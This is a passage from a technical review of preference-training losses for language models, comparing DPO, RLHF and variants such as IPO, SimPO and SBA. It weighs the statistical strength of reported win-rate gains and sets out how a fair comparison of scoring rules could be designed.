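| 10 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 | any above ½ |
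| 20 | 0.88 | 0.98 | never | never |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | never | never |

The optimal margin under the squared and hinge losses is never above 1, so at this β they can't correct a pair with c above 10, however strongly annotators agree. The same limit keeps the policy near the reference model when labels look certain, so a developer who wants that protection has to either accept more wrong rankings or lower β.

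Wrong rankings aren't necessarily harmful, since the policy may rarely write either response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose with the win rate early in training but kept rising later as the win rate fell.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The main theorem of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy ranks every pair in the data correctly. If the true rewards for a pair differ by Δr, that policy ranks the pair correctly only when c is less than Δr/β.

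The condition correctly identifies pairs that the optimal policy ranks wrongly, but the two methods can agree without it. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. The proof that the methods diverge relies on DPO's loss falling as the preferred response's lead grows. This happens for any pair whose labels all favour the same response, including pairs that satisfy the condition. If the data contain both labels in the proportions that Bradley-Terry predicts, the minority labels stop the lead from growing, and DPO's optimum matches RLHF's for every value of c. The divergence in the proof therefore comes from the earlier problem of apparently certain preferences.

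Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Their average for Δr/β is 0.20, so Δr averages 0.02, which would mean that annotators choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. If they chose it 80% of the time, Δr/β would be 13.9. If every pair had this value and the reference model's log-ratios followed a bell curve with the paper's standard deviation of 47, about 34% of pairs would violate the condition. That share is still large, which supports the finding that a poor reference model leaves many rankings wrong under both RLHF and DPO.

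The paper's remedy subtracts an extra amount from the margin before applying the logistic loss, so the policy must move further from the reference model. The researchers tested it on reference models they had trained on rejected responses. With a fifth of the data used this way, the length-corrected win rate was 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. The extra amount changes the optimum by design, so the gain doesn't show that DPO had missed the RLHF optimum.

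Besides a flexible policy and complete training, the equivalence requires that the comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses. Preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt out of a vast number of possible ones, so this condition fails for almost every prompt. RLHF can still score a new response with its reward model and apply the KL penalty to it. In DPO, the probability of that response depends on how training on other responses affects it through the shared parameters.

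## Comparisons of losses in language-model training

The best-controlled experiments on language models have found little difference between losses when β is chosen separately for each loss. Some papers report much larger gains from a new loss. The most relevant of these papers used the same β for every loss, tuned an extra parameter of the new loss, and tested on 100 prompts.

### Six losses, each with its own β

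Tang and colleagues ran an early controlled test on a summarisation task. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of summaries and used it to relabel the training data. They then trained much smaller policies on those labels with six losses: logistic, Savage, exponential, hinge, squared and truncated squared. For each loss they tried a range of β and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps, and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. In each test, the large model compared the policy's summaries with those of a fixed policy trained directly against the same judge. Because the large model both labelled the training data and judged the results, the test measured how well each policy had learned the preferences it was trained on.

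They plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. Under every loss, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further away. The six curves looked alike, with similar peaks at similar divergences. The losses differed mainly in the β they needed. The squared and truncated squared losses did best near β = 1 and the others near β = 10. (These values are rough. A separate breakdown for the logistic loss puts its best overall results near β = 1.)

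The curvature ratio from earlier explains only part of this pattern. It predicts that the logistic loss needs twice the β of the squared loss, rather than the ten times observed. It also predicts that the exponential loss needs the same β as the squared loss, but the exponential loss did best near β = 10, like the logistic loss. Unlike the squared loss, the exponential and logistic losses both keep falling as the margin grows.

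The comparison between the logistic and Savage losses comes closest to testing the scoring rule alone, because these losses are the log and Brier rules with the same sigmoid link and the same definition of reward. Policies trained with the two losses reached similar peak win rates at similar values of β, and at large β they stayed about equally close to the starting model.

The test could have missed a modest difference, because each win rate came from 256 prompts and so had a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. The exponential loss seemed slightly better than the others, but Tang and colleagues warn that this may not be statistically significant. Short training is a less likely explanation for the similar results. If the batch size was 32, as in their other runs, 20,000 steps would cover 640,000 pairs, or about seven passes over a dataset of roughly 93,000.

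In a second test, they trained on the original human labels and had another language model, PaLM-2, judge 2,000 summaries. The best β was now between 0.1 and 1 for every loss, and the peak win rates were again similar. When they compared the losses directly at β = 0.1, most results were close to even. The best β therefore depends on the labels and the evaluation method as well as the loss.

### Losses that share DPO's optimum

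Kim and colleagues compared DPO with other members of their ratio-matching family. All of these losses have the same optimal policy as DPO, so switching between them changes the scoring rule but not the target policy. They trained Pythia-2.8B with each loss for one epoch on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, always with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's responses with the annotators' preferred responses and with the starting model's responses.

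| Model | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA, best λ | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

Preference training usually makes a model's responses less varied, so a loss that raises both win rate and entropy would be valuable. SBA was the only loss that beat DPO on all five of the paper's measures.

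These results may be consistent with the earlier test. Training with two different losses at the same β can end at different points on the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Kim and colleagues don't report the divergence, so SBA may have had a better curve or just a better stopping point. DPO's entropy fell further below the starting model's than SBA's did, which could mean that DPO's policy had moved further and passed its peak win rate. In that case, a larger β or fewer training steps would have helped DPO.

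All of these losses use the sigmoid link, so they regularise equally near the reference model. Their best values of β should therefore differ less than those of the logistic and squared losses, but they may still differ because the losses treat large margins very differently.

### How much chance could contribute

The win rates come from 100 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with their order swapped the second time, for a total of 200 verdicts. If the two verdicts on a pair were independent, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 3.5 points. If they always agreed, the second would add no information and the standard error would be 5 points. The two verdicts agree in every example printed in the paper, which suggests the standard error is closer to 5 points.

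SBA leads DPO by 8.5 points. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is 5 to 7 points, so the lead is 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors. Using the same prompts for both models may reduce the standard error somewhat.

The winning λ was also the best of eight values. The next table gives the win rate against preferred responses for each λ, with and without the paper's scaling.

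| λ | Unscaled loss | Scaled loss (SBA) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| 0 | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.2 | training failed | 57.0% |
| 1.5 | training failed | 53.5% |
| 2 | training failed | 47.0% |
| 3 | training failed | 46.0% |

The eight SBA scores average 51.8% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which sampling error alone could produce. If all eight settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would typically score 5 to 7 points above the average, and the actual best is 5.3 points above it. But the scores rise and fall fairly smoothly with λ, which would be unusual if the differences were all due to chance.

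Comparing the two columns gives another estimate of the noise. At each λ, SBA is the unscaled loss divided by a constant, 4(1 + λ), so both columns use the same scoring rule. These runs use RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does and should therefore cancel most of the effect of a constant factor. Yet the scores differ by 5 points at λ = 0 and by 6 points at λ = 1. The scoring rule can't be responsible for these gaps, which come from either chance or a side effect of gradient size. The KLIEP and LSIF results in the first table are the unscaled losses at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so most of SBA's lead over them also comes from chance or gradient size.

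Scaling the loss helped at larger λ, where training with the unscaled loss failed because the gradients became too large. This practical advantage concerns training stability rather than which preferences the model learns.

The summarisation result is stronger. Kim and colleagues trained the open model GPT-J with β = 0.5 and λ = −½, which is the exponential loss on half the margin. Its summaries beat the annotators' preferred ones 61% of the time, compared with 47% for DPO, a gap of at least two standard errors. However, λ = −½ did no better than DPO on the dialogues. The new loss also had a limit that DPO's loss normally lacks, so that a pair stopped contributing once its predicted probability reached about 0.976. Methods such as RePO suggest that such a limit can be useful on its own, so the gain may come from the limit, the scoring rule or both.

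### Baselines from other papers

Kim and colleagues also tested larger models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO's definition of the margin but replaced the logistic loss with SBA. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from SimPO's 53.7% to 55.9%, and the uncorrected win rate rose from 47.5% to 51.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, the score rose from 36.5% to 38.0%, but the new score's 95% confidence interval, 35.5% to 39.7%, includes SimPO's result.

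With Mistral-7B, replacing DPO's loss raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 19.1%. Replacing SimPO's loss with a mixture of the SBA and logistic losses raised it from 21.5% to 23.7%. The reported standard error is 1.5 points. If SimPO's score is about as uncertain, the 2.2-point gain over SimPO is roughly one standard error of the difference and could come from the sampling of prompts. The 4-point gain over DPO is harder to attribute to sampling.

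All of these comparisons favour the new loss, which is stronger evidence than any one of them. But the baseline scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, so the gaps may also reflect differences between the two groups in software versions, in how long they searched for good settings, and in chance variation between training runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents an open family of models, warns against comparing even its own tuning results across tables, because the checkpoints and test versions changed. Some of those results also used a different judge from the final evaluation.

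An outside group has since tested the SBA loss and found no advantage. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote their own implementation, using the published settings, and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With Mistral-7B, SBA averaged 58.3% and DPO 59.3%. With Llama-3-8B, SBA averaged 65.7% and DPO 66.2%. The reported errors on the individual benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference, so these results don't show that SBA is worse either. They also don't directly contradict the earlier win rates, since a model can write more appealing answers without knowing more. But in a test of diversity, Nguyen and colleagues describe both SBA and DPO as having lower entropy and more repetitive samples, whereas Kim and colleagues found that SBA increased diversity.

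### Changing the reward instead of the scoring rule

Benchmark tables of DPO variants often mix two kinds of change. Some variants, such as IPO, replace the function applied to the margin. Others, such as SimPO, keep the logistic loss but redefine the margin.

The Llama-3-8B results collected by Kim and colleagues include both kinds.

| Method | Change from DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
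|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| IPO | squared loss | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| SLiC | hinge loss, plus a supervised term | 33.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| SimPO | new definition of the margin | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| SBA with SimPO's margin | new margin and new scoring rule | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

IPO does worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly better on Arena-Hard, so the table doesn't show which loss is better. SLiC's low scores are weak evidence about the hinge loss, because SLiC also trains the policy to imitate reference answers. Tang and colleagues tested the hinge loss without this imitation term and found it competitive. SimPO improves the length-controlled win rate by 5.5 points but leaves the uncorrected win rate unchanged, as we might expect from a method that corrects for length.

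The dialogue experiments show that the definition of reward can matter a lot even when the loss stays logistic. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with another divergence. Its win rate against preferred responses was 34.5% with the forward KL divergence and 53.5% with the χ² divergence, and entropy was 3.35 and 2.37, respectively. These differences are much larger than those among the losses that share DPO's optimum. Switching from the logistic loss to SBA raised the forward-KL win rate to 39.5%, still well below that of ordinary DPO.

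Nguyen and colleagues changed the definition of reward in another way. Their method keeps the SBA family, with λ = 0, but computes a margin at every token position and averages the losses. The two responses have different beginnings before a given position, so the method also corrects for one beginning being better than the other. Its best version averaged 70.5% on the six benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, nearly 5 points above their ordinary SBA run. DPO and ordinary SBA differed by only half a point.

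### β and the learning rate

Tuning each loss separately is difficult because the training loss is a poor guide to the best β. For a pair with log-ratio ρ, the DPO loss depends only on the product βρ. A policy with β = 0.1 and ρ = 10 has a loss of 0.31, and so does one with β = 0.01 and ρ = 100, although the second policy has moved ten times as far from the reference model. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches 0.69 for any policy.

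*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) found that two runs with different β and learning rates had nearly the same loss, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. So neither training nor validation loss can show which β is better, or that one policy has moved several times further than another. The paper suggests plotting a recentred and rescaled version of the loss, which separates runs whose ordinary loss curves almost overlap.

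Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not transfer to another. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark results. A researcher who copies DPO's settings from an earlier paper and tunes only the new loss therefore probably gives the new loss an advantage. Nishimori and colleagues also didn't tune each loss separately in their flipped-label experiments.

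*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) used a fairer procedure to compare DPO and related methods. The researchers tried several values of β for each method and, for most methods, four learning rates at each β. They kept the best learning rate and plotted the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against KL divergence from the reference model. The plot shows the best quality each method reached at a given divergence, so a method can't look better just because its training ended at a more favorable divergence.

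Even a grid like this can be too narrow. For DPO and IPO on Llama models, results got steadily worse as the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the researchers left out the lowest rate. But 10⁻⁶ was the highest rate on the grid, so the best rate may have been higher.

### Repeated training runs

Two runs with the same loss can also produce different models, because the order of the data and other random choices differ. Testing on more prompts doesn't remove this source of error.

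*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) is unusual in repeating every run. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, with five random seeds for each. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the variants was significantly better than DPO. They estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the kind of training and about 50 for model size. They conclude that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and should put their effort into data and scale.

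The result rules out large gains more convincingly than small ones. DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, was 49.1%, with a reported spread of 0.6 points. If this is the standard deviation between seeds, a variant would need to lead by about 1.7 points to pass the corrected significance test with five runs on each side. The test would usually miss a one-point improvement. Accuracy on mathematics also doesn't show whether a model's preference probabilities are calibrated, or how the model would behave if many labels were wrong.

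A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests how much training runs can vary. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model, for 200 steps of eight pairs each, and compared their non-convex loss with the exponential loss rather than with DPO. A Gemini model judged the responses to AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Averaged over two runs, the non-convex loss won 53.0% of comparisons when its ceiling, a, was 3, 54.5% when it was 6 and 44.6% when it was 10.

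The two losses differ only on pairs that the model gets wrong by more than a certain margin, which is −0.41 for a = 3 and −1.61 for a = 10. They therefore differ least when a = 10, so that contest should have been the closest to even, but it was the most lopsided. With 805 prompts, the standard error from sampling is under 2 points, so the result probably reflects variation between training runs. The researchers say the experiment isn't meant to support firm conclusions.

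### Reward models and online training

Reward models should be easier to compare, because they can be tested on labelled pairs without generating text or using a judge. But the models in published comparisons usually differ in more than the scoring rule.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that reward models trained by regression beat Bradley-Terry models by a large margin across many base models. The two datasets contained the same underlying samples but different annotations. The regression models used annotators' ratings, while the Bradley-Terry models used only which response was preferred, and their dataset left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. Ratings show how much better one response is, so the regression models had more information. The result is a good argument for collecting ratings, but it doesn't show that squared error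 is better than log loss on the same labels. The paper also notes that earlier work found the two approaches about equal for models with around 70 billion parameters.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss on reward models, each designed to widen the margin between the two responses. Several of these change the optimum as well as the weighting of examples. The focal loss in its usual form multiplies −log q by (1 − q)^γ to reduce the weight of easy examples. With γ = 2 and p = 0.8, its optimum is q = 0.63, so a model trained with it would understate annotators' preferences even with unlimited data. Another alternative divides the margin by a temperature T. With a flexible reward model and no regularisation, this only multiplies the optimal margins by T and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

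Accuracy is also a weak test of these losses. They differ most in the size of the margins, and margin size hardly affected accuracy in the earlier study of soft targets.

Online training makes it harder to isolate the effect of the loss. In online DPO, the policy generates new responses during training, and a judge or reward model labels them. If two losses produce slightly different policies early on, those policies will then be trained on different pairs. *Apertus 1.5* reports sweeps of β, learning rate and batch size for offline DPO, length-normalised DPO and online DPO. These sweeps compare definitions of reward and sources of responses. To compare scoring rules as well, a developer would need to vary the loss within each method.

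### A test of the scoring rule alone

A comparison that isolated the scoring rule would use the same definition of the margin, such as DPO's, and the same sigmoid link for every loss, so that all strictly proper rules had the same optimum. Every run would start from the same model and train on the same pairs. Any limit on the margin would apply to all the losses or to none.

The researchers would next scale the losses to have the same slope at a margin of zero, for instance by doubling the Brier loss and dividing KLIEP by 4. This makes it easier to search the same range of learning rates for each. They would give each loss the same number of trials over β and the learning rate, and extend the grid until the best settings were no longer at its edge. A loss with an additional parameter, such as SBA's λ, would get no extra trials. They would choose the settings on one set of prompts and compare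 the losses on another, because the best score in a large search is likely to be inflated by luck.

The final comparison would show win rate across a range of KL divergences, with several training seeds for each loss. It would also need many more than 100 prompts. At a 5% significance level and with independent errors, detecting a 5-point difference between two win rates with 80% probability takes about 1,600 prompts per model, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce these numbers.

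The labels should come from known probabilities, so that researchers can check whether the trained policies recover those probabilities. Tang and colleagues already used a large model as the source of preferences. If such a model gives a probability for each pair, researchers can draw the pair's labels at random from it. They can also vary the number of labels per pair, the number of passes over the data and the share of flipped labels.

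In theory, the log rule should need the least data when the model is correct, the labels are clean and the margins vary widely. If some labels are wrong and the model already contradicts them confidently, training with the Brier rule should fit them less. In a short run that leaves most margins between −1 and 1, the two rules should produce almost the same model. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of margins with the win rates, because a tie is expected when margins stay small and doesn't show that the rules would agree at larger margins.
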